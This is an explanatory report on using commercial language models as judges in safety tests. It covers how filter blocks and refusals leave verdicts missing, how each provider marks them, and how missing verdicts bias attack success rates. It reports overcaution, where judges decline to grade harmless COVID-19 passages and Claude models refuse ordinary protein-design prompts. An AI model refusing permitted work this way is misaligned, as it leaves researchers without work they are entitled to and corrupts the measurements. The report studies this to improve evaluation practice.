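# When commercial AI models decline to grade harmful content

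## How commercial models are used to grade harmful answers

Developers and outside researchers test language models by sending them requests they should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud, malware or weapons, and counting how often the models help anyway. One test can produce thousands of answers, far more than a small team can read, so researchers often ask a second language model, called the *judge*, to label each answer as harmful help or not. The judge is often a commercial model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies train their models, and run filters around them, to avoid the kind of text that a safety test produces.

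In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) define a judge as a model that receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction on what to decide, then returns a label from a small fixed set. This definition also applies to grading harmful answers, although their benchmark measures whether rewording the instruction changes the verdict, and none of its four tasks concerns harmful answers. They attribute the popularity of judges to low cost, speed and a correlation with human preference high enough for judges to have replaced human annotators in much of language model evaluation.

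### One item, from request to score

In a hypothetical test with 200 harmful requests, a program sends the first request, such as one for help with card fraud, to the *target model*, the model under test. The target model either refuses or writes an answer. The program then builds a prompt for the judge from an instruction, a definition of harmful help, the original request, the target model's answer and the list of permitted labels. Judge prompts tend to be strict about format. For example, one JudgeSense template for checking facts includes the instruction "Answer YES or NO only." A few lines of code, called the parser, look for the label in the judge's reply and store a 1 for harmful help or a 0 for anything else.

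The *attack success rate* is the average of those stored values:

attack success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

N is the number of requests, and each y is the label, 1 or 0, for the answer to one request. If the judge labels 60 of the 200 answers as harmful help, the attack success rate is 30%. The formula requires a label for every answer.

The judge receives the harmful request and the target model's reply, which is either a polite refusal or, if the attack worked, a harmful answer. Successful attacks, which the test is meant to count, therefore expose the judge to the most objectionable text.

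### Closed models and trained classifiers

A *closed model* is one that outsiders can reach only through its provider's service, under the provider's terms and filters. A researcher turns it into a judge just by writing a prompt, so it is still the general-purpose assistant that other customers use, with the same training to refuse dangerous requests. The method is attractive because it is flexible. Someone who wants a five-point scale instead of yes or no, or a narrower definition of harmful help, can edit the prompt and run the program again.

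A *trained classifier* is a model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) only to label text as harmful or not. Researchers can usually download it and run it on their own machines, where no company can block the request or suspend their account. The classifier is also unlikely to refuse, because it was trained to output labels. However, it is less flexible than a prompted model. Its standard for harm comes from its training examples, and a researcher who disagrees with that standard may have to train it again.

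A general-purpose open model that a researcher downloads and prompts to act as a judge is a middle case. Running it locally removes the provider's filter and terms but not the model's training to refuse.

### Where grading can fail

Grading with a closed model can go wrong in four places:

- The provider's filter, a separate system that scans what goes into the model or what comes out, stops the request, and no label comes back.
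- The model itself writes a refusal where the label should be.
- The model returns a perfectly readable label that rates harmful text as less harmful than human graders do, which is a *softened verdict*.
- The provider acts against the account. OpenAI, for instance, sends a warning email to organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, and cuts off their access to GPT-5 if such requests continue, usually past seven days.

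Filters and account rules are part of the provider's service, but any prompted model can refuse in writing or soften its verdict, including one running on the researcher's own hardware.

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. Losing the account stops the experiment. A filter stop or a written refusal is visible in the response, as long as the grading program reads the right field. A softened verdict looks like any other verdict, so finding it requires a comparison with human labels.

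The word "refusal" is ambiguous. Safety researchers use it when a target model turns down a harmful request, which is the outcome they want. Anthropic's service returns it to mark a filtered request, and Bellibatlu and colleagues use it for a judge whose provider stopped the reply. A column headed "refusals" could therefore indicate a well-behaved target model or a failed measurement. It is safer to say that target models refuse and judges *decline*. A judge declines when it gives no verdict because the model or its provider's filter will not handle the text. A *block* is a decline that comes from the provider's filter and is marked as such in the data the service returns.

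### What a block looks like to a program

A program reaches a closed model over the web, and every response carries a status code: 200 for success, or a number in the 400s or 500s for an error. Most blocks do not produce an error code.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a block as a normal response with status 200 whose `stop_reason` field reads "refusal" instead of "end_turn", the value for a finished reply. The field that should hold the label is empty, or holds a fragment if the filter interrupted the reply, and Anthropic tells developers to discard such fragments. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that anyone who monitors only error rates will miss these responses. In a batch job, where a researcher submits many items at once and collects the results later, the service lists a blocked item as "succeeded", so a batch of 5,000 answers can show 5,000 successes even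 when several hundred labels are missing.

A second field gives the reason. Anthropic names five categories:

- "cyber", for help with malware or exploits
- "bio", for dangerous laboratory methods and similar harms
- "frontier_llm", for work that could help build competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply
- "general_harms", for the rest of the usage policy

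The category can also stay empty permanently when a block fits none of the listed categories. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can set off several of these filters.

The category "reasoning_extraction" has nothing to do with harmful text, yet it can catch a judge. Researchers often ask a judge to reason before it gives a label, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in structured output among the common triggers. A grading run can thus lose verdicts because of the form of the judge prompt, whatever the target model wrote. Anyone who counts blocks as a sign of how the judge reacts to harmful content needs to separate this category from the others first. (It also costs money. Anthropic charges for a block that arrives before any output if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", and does not charge in the other categories.)

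Anthropic also offers an opt-in setting that retries a blocked request on another Claude model. If the second model answers, the program receives a label and an ordinary `stop_reason`, even though a different judge graded that item. The response includes the name of the model that answered. Unless the program records that name, the published results will attribute both models' verdicts to one judge.

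Other providers use a different field and value for this marker. *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for its older interface, lists "content_filter" as the value of `finish_reason` when OpenAI's filters have removed content. In the newer interface, Responses, the same value appears in a field that explains why a reply is incomplete, according to separate OpenAI documentation. A program ported from one interface to the other can therefore miss blocks even though the provider is the same.

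Google's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes blocked prompts from blocked replies. When a prompt is blocked, the response includes a `blockReason`. When a reply is blocked, the `finishReason` field is "SAFETY" if the adjustable harm filters acted, "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" if a fixed filter found banned material (usually child sexual abuse material), "SPII" if it found sensitive personal information, and "RECITATION" if the reply may be copied from a source. In each of these cases, Google removes the reply's text. According to an answer in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a block returns status code 200.

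Two services are exceptions. According to *Content filtering overview*, Microsoft's Azure cloud service returns an error (status 400) when its filter rejects a prompt, and status 200 with "content_filter" when it rejects a reply. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra safeguards on the company's most capable models for cybersecurity, which return an error with the code "cyber_policy". These errors can cause a problem, because many programs respond to any error by sending the request again. Resending makes sense when a server is overloaded, but after a filter rejection it submits the same harmful text to the same filter several times.

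| Service | What the filter stopped | How the block arrives | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Request, or reply partway through | Successful response | `stop_reason`: "refusal" |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Reply | Ordinary response object | `finish_reason`: "content_filter" |
| OpenAI, Responses | Reply | Response marked incomplete | `incomplete_details.reason`: "content_filter" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity safeguards | Request, or all access for a time | Error | code "cyber_policy" |
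| Google | Prompt | Successful response | `blockReason`, for example "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" |
| Google | Reply | Successful response | `finishReason`: "SAFETY" and others |
| Microsoft, Azure | Prompt | Error, status 400 | code "content_filter" |
| Microsoft, Azure | Reply | Successful response | `finish_reason`: "content_filter" |

If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and says so in the response. Azure can therefore block an answer one day and let the same judge model grade it the next.

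### When the model itself writes the refusal

A decline that the model writes is harder to detect because the service treats it as an ordinary completed reply. Anthropic classes these refusals as standard text responses. Google describes the same behaviour in its image models. The model writes that it cannot help, and the finish reason is "STOP", the value for any completed reply. The parser then fails because the reply contains an apology instead of YES or NO.

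OpenAI is a partial exception. Its older interface, according to OpenAI, has a separate field for refusals the model generates, and its Responses interface gives them their own content type. A program has to check those places for a refusal, because the field for ordinary text may be empty.

How a failed parse is recorded depends on the parser. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues sort every call into a verdict, a decline that the provider flagged, or malformed output, and they never assign malformed output to the nearest label. But the malformed group includes both declines in the model's own words and badly phrased verdicts, so the count of flagged declines is a lower limit on how often the judge declined. A looser parser can record a verdict that the judge never gave. For example, if it searches the reply for the word "harmful", it will find it in "I can't assess harmful material"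 and count the decline as a verdict.

### Why checking for one marker gives false zeros

Suppose a researcher writes a grading program that uses Claude as the judge and counts a decline whenever `stop_reason` is "refusal". The researcher then adds Gemini and OpenAI judges, and each of the three providers blocks 50 of 1,000 items. The program correctly reports 50 declines for Claude. Gemini returns "SAFETY" in a differently named field, so the program misses the decline and passes the empty reply to the parser, which logs a formatting failure. The same thing happens with "content_filter" from OpenAI. The results then show a 5% decline rate for Claude and no declines for the other two judges, which appear to have trouble following the output format, although each provider blocked 50 items.

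Bellibatlu and colleagues describe this error and guard against it by keeping every provider's marker in one list, ignoring capitalization, and storing the original string with each record. They separate declines from malformed output because a decline means the provider halted the call before any judgement came back, whereas malformed output means the model completed a reply that the parser could not read.

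A list of markers still needs to be kept up to date. The JudgeSense paper mentions the Google values "SAFETY" and "RECITATION", but Google now documents several more, along with the separate field for blocked prompts. Google's example of a blocked prompt contains no reply object, so a program that goes straight to the reply's `finishReason` won't find one.

Some reported counts of zero declines are accurate, which makes the false ones harder to spot. Google leaves its adjustable harm filters off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, though its fixed filters always apply. If a recent Gemini judge shows no declines, it may have had no blocks, or the researcher may have counted its blocks as formatting failures. A researcher who kept the responses can check which happened.

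## How missing verdicts change an attack success rate

The attack success rate averages a judge's verdicts, so when the judge declines to grade some of the N answers in a test, the researcher has to decide how to handle the missing verdicts. Three simple choices give three different rates from the same verdicts.

### Three rates from the same verdicts

In a test of N answers, let S be the number the judge grades as harmful help, F the number it grades as harmless, and D the number it declines to grade, so that S + F + D = N. For example, a test of 1,000 answers might have S = 190, F = 760 and D = 50.

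| Treatment of declines | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | S / (S + F) | 190 / 950 = 20% |
| Count them as harmless | S / N | 190 / 1,000 = 19% |
| Count them as harmful | (S + D) / N | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |

The *coverage* of this test, the share of answers for which the judge returned a usable verdict, is (S + F) / N, or 95%. Formatting failures and broken connections also lower coverage, and they count toward D in this calculation because they too leave answers without a usable verdict.

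If the judge had graded everything, its rate would have been at least 19%, because it gave 190 harmful verdicts, and at most 24%, because only 50 labels are missing. The second and third rows of the table are therefore the lower and upper bounds on this *full-coverage rate*, and the gap between them is D/N, here five percentage points. The rate with declines dropped always lies within these bounds.

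A five-point difference matters much more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the judge grades 10 answers as harmful and 940 as harmless, and again declines 50. Dropping the declines gives a rate of about 1%, but the upper bound, which counts them all as harmful, is 6%. A well-defended model can easily get results like these.

The bounds account only for missing labels. If the judge is also too lenient, some of the 760 answers it labeled harmless are harmful, and the true rate may exceed 24%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from an ideal standard of attack success that researchers usually can't consult. Conclusions about safety concern the ideal standard, and the judge is often a very imperfect stand-in for it.

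### Where the bounds come from

Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), they are called this because they rest on no assumptions and so give the widest range of values consistent with the data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) traces a related idea to 1954, when the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a cautious treatment of surveys that some people do not answer. Cochran later thought the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Formal analysis of the bounds began with a 1989 paper by Manski.

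The derivation splits the answers into graded and declined ones. Written for a judge's verdicts, it reads:

P(harmful) = P(harmful | graded) × P(graded) + P(harmful | declined) × P(declined)

P stands for a share of answers, and the vertical bar means "among those that are". A test measures every term on the right except P(harmful | declined). In the example, the known terms are 20%, 95% and 5%. The result is 19% if the unknown share is 0 and 24% if it is 1.

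A larger test does not narrow this range. With 950 graded answers, the sampling error on a rate of 20% is about ±2.5 percentage points. With ten times as many, it falls to about ±0.8 points, but the bounds stay five points apart if the judge still declines 5% of all answers.

Many researchers prefer reporting a single number to reporting a range. Manski objects that a single number requires an assumption about the missing data, and that the usual one, that data are "missing at random", is seldom credible. It means that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with its value. If this were true, declined answers would be harmful as often as graded ones, and dropping the declines would give the right rate. Manski sees wide agreement that the assumption is credible in perhaps one setting, an ideal randomised experiment.

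A researcher could make a weaker assumption, that declined answers are at least as likely to be harmful as graded ones. The attack success rate calculated without the declined answers then becomes the lower bound, which narrows the range from 19–24% to 20–24%. Whether even this assumption holds depends on why the judge declined.

### How far off is the rate when declines are dropped?

Call the harmful share among graded answers g, and the harmful share among declined answers d. The full-coverage rate is a weighted average of the two, and subtracting g from it leaves the error:

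full-coverage rate − g = (D/N) × (d − g)

If 40 of the 50 declined answers in the example were harmful, d is 80% and g is 20%. The full-coverage rate is then (190 + 40) / 1,000, or 23%. Dropping the declines understates it by 3 points, which is 5% of the 60-point gap between d and g.

Survey statisticians reason the same way about people who do not respond. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), the bias depends on both the nonresponse rate and how respondents differ from nonrespondents, so a falling response rate increases the potential for bias but not necessarily the bias itself. A judge that declines 10% of answers does not bias the attack success rate if declined and graded answers are harmful equally often, but one that declines 2% understates it by 1.8 points if all the declined answers and 10% of the graded ones are harmful.

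Counting declined answers as harmless understates the full-coverage rate by the number of harmful declined answers divided by N, which is 4 points in the example. It never overstates the rate. When declined answers are harmful more often than graded ones, dropping them produces a smaller error than counting them as harmless.

### Why declines are unlikely to be random

Successful attacks give the judge the most dangerous text to read, so the judge is likely to decline some of the answers that the test is meant to count. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) provide some direct evidence of this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, where a second judge labelled 167 of 240 declined answers harmful.

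Dropping declined answers can also overstate the attack success rate. A judge prompt includes the original request, so a filter may block it even when the target model refused. Suppose a filter blocks almost everything on one dangerous topic, and the target model refuses almost every request on that topic. If only 2 of the 50 declined answers are harmful, the full-coverage rate is 19.2%, and dropping the declines overstates it by 0.8 points. Because the bias can go in either direction, a researcher can't fix a published rate by adding a standard correction for declines.

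Missing verdicts can cluster even when the subject is harmless. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examines judges that scored 1,200 responses from an AI dental hygiene coach on seven metrics. One judge, Qwen3.8-27, was missing only 54 of its 8,400 scores, but 25 of those were for one metric, instruction following, and 19 of the 25 concerned responses from one model family. Another judge's missing scores clustered in longer prompts. When the researchers reran the missing items on the judges they hosted locally, the same scores were missing again, so repeating a request until a label appears may not work.

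The dental study also shows that coverage depends on whether scores or responses are counted. Qwen3.8-27 returned 99.4% of its scores, but the missing ones affected 53 responses, so only 95.6% of responses had a complete set. With the same gaps, a safety test that combines several scores into one verdict on harm would lose 4.4% of its verdicts, rather than 0.6%.

### When declines reverse a ranking

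Researchers often use attack success rates to compare attacks, or to compare target models. Suppose two attacks each produce 100 answers:

| Attack | Harmful | Harmless | Declined | Rate with declines dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% | 30% to 60% |
| B | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 45% |

With declines dropped, B's rate is two points higher than A's. But if 25 of A's 30 declined answers were harmful, A's rate would be 55%, ten points above B's. The order changes even if the declines are much closer to random. A overtakes B once 16 of the 30 are harmful, which is 53%, not far above the 43% among the answers the judge graded.

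The grader may decline to grade more of the successes of an attack that produces more alarming answers, making that attack look weaker. Likewise, a target model that writes detailed dangerous answers may cause more declines than one that gives vague answers, and so appear safer.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. If a certain kind of patient drops out of only one treatment group, the results may show a difference that the treatment did not cause, according to *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods*. The paper's remedy includes comparing the groups twice, first assuming that every missing patient in the new-treatment group did well and every missing patient in the control group did badly, and then assuming the reverse. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of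 clinical trials* explains that these two calculations give the largest and smallest effects compatible with the data.

Under the same check, attack A could be anywhere from 15 points behind attack B to 15 points ahead, so the verdicts are not enough to tell which attack works better. If the judge had also declined some of B's answers, the range would be wider, because its width is the sum of the two decline shares. A ranking is certain to hold despite missing verdicts only when the leader's lower bound is above the other attack's upper bound.

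### Comparing on the same items

Comparing 43% with 45% is also a problem because A's rate covers 70 requests and B's covers 100. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Dropping declines can unintentionally create this kind of mismatch.

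The usual remedy is to keep only the items for which every compared answer has a verdict. Suppose both attacks used the same 100 requests, and 25 of B's 45 harmful answers came from the 30 requests for which A has no verdict. On the other 70 requests, B has 20 harmful answers, a rate of 29%, compared with 43% for A. B appeared to lead only because the full count included those 30 requests, where any successes by A could not be counted.

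This comparison is fairer, but it can still rank A and B in the wrong order for the full set. If only 3 of B's harmful answers came from those 30 requests, B scores 42 out of 70, or 60%, which is higher than A's rate on the common items. But if 25 of A's declined answers were harmful, A would have the higher rate over all 100 requests, 55% to 45%. The common items don't show how many of the excluded answers were harmful, so the bounds are still needed.

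When a study compares judges, it can have them all grade identical answers, which makes it easy to find the items that every judge graded. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for three Claude judges that had declined different numbers of items. All three had answered the same 187 of 250 items under both wordings of the instruction. Using only those 187 items changed each judge's result by 0.008 or less, so the difference between the judges did not come from the items they had skipped. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report a harsher figure, which counts every declined call as a disagreement between the two wordings.

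### Rewording the instruction

Editing the judge prompt may change which answers get a verdict. In the first example, the judge graded 950 answers and the rate was 20%. Suppose a reworded prompt asks for the same labels, and the judge now grades all 1,000 answers, including the 40 harmful ones it had declined before. The rate rises to 23%, though all 950 answers graded both times could have kept the same label. A reader could mistake this rise for a sign that the new wording made the judge stricter.

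Comparing the two instructions on only those 950 answers would show that no label had changed, but it would miss the main effect of the rewording, which was to make the judge answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat a decline as an outcome of rewording. They separately report the share of pairs in which the judge declined under only one wording, because an analysis limited to answered pairs leaves these pairs out.

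The paper also applies worst-case bounds to the judge that declined most often. That judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, because 130 of its 500 pairs lacked a usable comparison. The width of the range again equals the missing share, 130/500 = 0.26. The paper reports this wide range because a single figure would depend on an assumption no one can check.

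Some researchers deliberately allow missing verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle both images and text, added an instruction that let the judge answer "N/A" when it could not assess a response. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL then chose "N/A" nearly half the time on one type of deliberately altered sample. The paper left the samples answered "N/A" out of the score and reported their share separately, so readers can see how much of the test the score covers. The remaining verdicts were as unreliable as before.

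### Why a score needs its coverage

*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions inside stories, reports an extreme case in which the provider's filter stopped the target model, rather than the grader, from answering. Of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, the filter blocked 585 and one failed in transmission. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the remaining 14.

The model looks almost perfect if the missing attempts are dropped, but it scores about 2% if they count as failures. Neither number is a reasonable estimate of how well the model solves the puzzles, and the coverage of 14 out of 600 makes that obvious. The filter's behaviour also varied between models from the same company, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. A leaderboard that scores blocks as failures therefore ranks models partly by how often a filter lets the questions through.

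Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* how missing answers can remove the pattern that researchers are looking for. They studied target models' refusals in tests for bias, where researchers often delete refusals before scoring. They gave three small open models prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions, and collected 360 responses to each of two sets of prompts. One set asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take.

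All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. A study that deletes refusals before scoring cannot detect this difference between nationalities.

Putting the refusals back did not help. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven scoring tools, including word lists and model judges, and the tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased text mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, on the first set of prompts, including the refusals lowered the likelihood of a bias flag for North Korean responses from 2.38 to 2.03 times that for American ones, so the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. Counting a judge's refusals to grade as harmless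 verdicts lowers an attack success rate in much the same way. One word list seemed to pick up the difference, but only because it contains the word "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

The result also depended on the filter, which originally looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals that used a curly one. Correcting this raised the ratio of the North Korean refusal rate to the American rate in the second set from 1.15 to 1.76.

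The evidence is limited because only one of the three models refused anything, all three are small, and prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than bias. The comparison with judges is also imperfect, because a refusal in the bias study is itself a way of treating someone worse, while a judge's refusal leaves another model's answer unlabeled.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate before any filtering, separately for each group under study, so that readers know what the published rate is a share of. The equivalent for attack success rates is to report coverage for each attack, target model and category of harm in the comparison. The combined coverage of 85% for attacks A and B doesn't show that every missing verdict belongs to A.

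## A judge that declined a quarter of COVID-19 research passages

A judge can also decline text that contains nothing harmful. JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, tests whether rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdict. On a task built from COVID-19 research, one Claude model declined about a quarter of its calls, and another declined about one in twenty. The other 23 judges compared the same passages and declined none.

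### What the judges had to do

The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rates the coherence of a text from 1 to 5 (250), picks the more relevant of two passages (250), or picks the better of two answers (130). Bellibatlu and colleagues gave these items to 25 judges trained by eight companies, not including OpenAI.

For each task, the researchers wrote five wordings of the same instruction and sent every item with two of them. They also sent some prompts again unchanged, because a judge may give different answers to the same prompt. The study's main result is the gap between agreement on repeated prompts and agreement on reworded ones. On the relevance task, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99% of the repeats but only 93% of the reworded pairs, so rewording lowered its agreement by about six points.

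The relevance task uses TREC-COVID, a collection of search queries and research papers about COVID-19. Each item consists of a query, a relevant passage and a distractor, and the judge answers A or B to pick the relevant passage. The 250 items cover 50 topics. Every item appears with the passages in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right only half the time. With two orders and two wordings, each judge received 1,000 calls, not counting repeats.

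### Who declined

| Judge, relevance task | Declined | Unreadable, among calls not declined | Agreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.7% | 22.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| The other 22 judges | 0% | 0% to 9.2% | 90.4% to 99.8% |

Sonnet and Opus declined nothing in the other three tasks, although the researchers' API credit ran out before either finished the one on preferred answers.

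The counts of zero blocks are more certain for some models than for others. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and Mistral Medium returned a readable verdict on every relevance call, so no blocks could have gone uncounted. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 5.6% unreadable output, which could in principle include blocks with a marker that the researchers had not listed.

The 24.7% is also less precise than a rate based on 1,000 calls would normally be, because the calls cover only 50 topics. Each topic has five items on average, and each item accounts for four calls. If something about a topic triggered the declines, Sonnet could have declined about 20 calls at a time, and 13 topics would be enough to explain the whole figure. Another 50 topics might give a quite different rate.

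### Verdicts, declines and unreadable output

Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts (58.3% coverage), 249 declines and 168 replies that the parser could not read. These counts imply a decline rate of 24.9%, slightly above the rate given in the paper. If the researchers had counted the declines as format errors, they would have reported a format error rate of 41.7%. The correct rate is 22.4% (168 of the 751 calls Sonnet did not decline), which is still poor for a judge that only had to answer A or B.

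The consistency score also treats the two kinds of missing verdict differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, because the model finished its answer. If the provider flags a decline, they remove the pair from the score, because the judge never reached a verdict to compare.

It may seem simpler to treat "declined" as a third label next to A and B. Consider a judge that receives 100 items under two wordings. It declines 60 of them both times, gives the same verdict twice on 20, and changes its verdict on the last 20:

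| Treatment of declined pairs | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| "Declined" is a third label | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
| Declines count as disagreement | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Declined pairs are removed | 20 / 40 | 50% |

This judge changed its verdict on half of the items it graded, yet it looks fairly consistent if "declined" is treated as a third label. Matching declines then count as agreement, so a judge that declined everything would score 100%. Counting declines as disagreement instead understates the judge's consistency, because it treats them as contradictory verdicts.

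Removing the pairs also has a drawback, so Bellibatlu and colleagues separately report the *discordance rate*, the share of pairs in which the judge declined exactly one of the two prompts. Another rate covers pairs in which the judge declined both. A judge that always declines the same items can have a high decline rate and a discordance rate of zero.

Sonnet seems to have come close to this. Of its 500 pairs, 130 lacked a usable comparison. If those are the pairs with at least one decline, the 249 declined calls mean that Sonnet declined both prompts in 119 pairs and one prompt in 11, which would make the discordance rate about 2%. This rate is calculated from the published counts and depends on that reading of the 130 pairs, but it suggests that the declines depended much more on the passages or the query than on the instruction.

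### Why Sonnet's consistency score is unusable

Sonnet's 78.9% agreement on repeats was the lowest of any judge on this task. The disagreements may not all be changes in its choice of passage, because unreadable replies also count as disagreement. An "A" followed by a reply the parser cannot read lowers the score as much as an "A" followed by a "B".

Bellibatlu and colleagues examine this case separately in an appendix. Sonnet's output was unreadable 32.7% of the time under one side of the wording pairs and 12.2% under the other, and its agreement on repeats was 68.5% and 89.3% respectively. Two of the five relevance instructions do not explicitly require a one-word answer, and the researchers had warned in their audit that replies to them might be harder to parse. Sonnet's apparent loss of 15.8 points from rewording is therefore largely a difference in how often the parser failed. The researchers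 leave the result in their table but draw no conclusion from it about sensitivity to wording, for which they had already set a minimum of 90% agreement on repeats.

The decline count does not have this problem, because it depends on the provider's marker, not the parser. But like any count of flagged declines, it is a lower limit on the total number of declines.

### What Anthropic's biology filters are for

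Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. These include filters that, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly long workflows that could lead to a catastrophe. The filters are meant to allow general scientific discussion, educational content and commonly available information. By that standard, they should also allow a request to judge which of two research passages better fits a query.

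When Anthropic first activated the filters, it acknowledged that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries. At the launch of Sonnet 4.5, it said that it had cut false positives to a tenth of their original level, and to half the level of May 2025, but that the filters could still flag normal content. Its support article advises developers to avoid biology and chemistry where their application doesn't need them, but someone grading answers about COVID-19 can hardly avoid biology.

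The same article recommends sending blocked requests to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that, according to the launch announcement, poses a lower risk of helping with such weapons. It also mentions exemptions for vetted researchers. Using a second judge creates other problems, which the next section covers, and Sonnet 4 was retired on June 15, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, so nobody can repeat the JudgeSense run on Anthropic's own service, though Bellibatlu and colleagues did publish their call records.

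The newer models have similar arrangements. A request blocked on Sonnet 5.5 may go to Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where dual-use requests (those that could serve both research and harm) go to Opus 5 instead. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology should stay with Opus 5.5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage submitted for grading can presumably trigger them as easily as a question can. Life sciences organisations can apply for verified access.

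As of September 2026, Anthropic counts biology among the filter categories in which it measures few false positives, but such a filter can still make many mistakes on a specialised dataset. Suppose that one request in 1,000 concerns virology research, and that the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of those and nothing else. Its false positive rate across all requests is then only 0.025%, but a researcher who works only with virology papers loses a quarter of the verdicts.

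### Did the filter cause the declines?

A safety filter probably caused the declines, but the evidence is indirect. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute them to the judge's safety behaviour and do not name a filter. The three Claude judges saw identical prompts, and the one that declined nothing, Haiku 4.5, was released under lighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* puts the model at Safety Level 2 because tests showed only limited risks in weapons production, and contrasts this with the stricter level for Sonnet 4.5. The declined calls typically returned no text at all, which is consistent with a filter stopping the request. Since the judge could answer only "A" or "B", the input is more likely than the output to have triggered the filter.

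Some models also refuse biology prompts when they are the target model rather than the judge. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same task on an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. Anthropic's four Claude models refused between 32% and 77% of the prompts about ordinary human proteins. Two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, refused more than half of them, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or fewer.

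Weidener and colleagues think the Claude refusals reflect Anthropic's service as a whole, including its filters, and not necessarily the model's judgement. They point out that 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals had the reason code "safety_policy", but the study assigned that code automatically to any response that a provider's filter had stopped, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Their test of different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) is more convincing. Rewriting the system prompt changed the Claude models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the three other models in the test by between 27 and 87 points. A filter that reacts mainly to the subject would explain both the small change in the Claude models' rates and why Sonnet in JudgeSense apparently declined the same items whatever instruction it received.

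Some of the 249 declines may have been the model's own decision, if Sonnet 4.5 worked in the same way as Claude Fable 5, a later model. Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 states that a filter's block and the model's own refusal both arrive with the `stop_reason` "refusal", and that the category field shows which filter acted. By contrast, Anthropic's general guide to refusals, as described earlier, classes the model's own refusals as ordinary text. A "bio" label on the declined calls would largely settle whether a filter had blocked them.

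### Why 24.7% is not a rate for grading jailbreaks

None of the JudgeSense tasks involves grading answers to harmful requests, so the decline rate for that kind of grading may be higher or lower than the rate for COVID-19 passages. The filters on Sonnet 4.5 target a narrow group of weapons. If they caused the declines, the same judge might grade hundreds of answers about card fraud or harassment without a block, but decline far more than a quarter of answers that give real help with a pathogen. In a test that covers many kinds of harm, the missing verdicts would then be concentrated in biology and chemistry, and the overall decline rate would depend mostly on how many such requests the test contains.

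Whether a model refuses depends on the type of task as well as the subject. In RefusalBench, among prompts about human proteins, the Claude models together refused 10% of those that asked them to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those that asked for help designing an enzyme. Choosing between two passages and deciding whether an answer counts as harmful help are different tasks from either of these.

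Opus 4.7, which appears in both studies, declined only 5.1% of the COVID-19 comparisons, about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's rate. But it refused 77% of the harmless protein prompts, more than twice the rate of any other Claude model in that study. A judge chosen for its COVID-19 result could therefore still decline to give many verdicts on another biology task. A trial run on a sample of the answers to be graded, with declines counted separately for each subject, would be a more reliable way to estimate how often a judge will decline.

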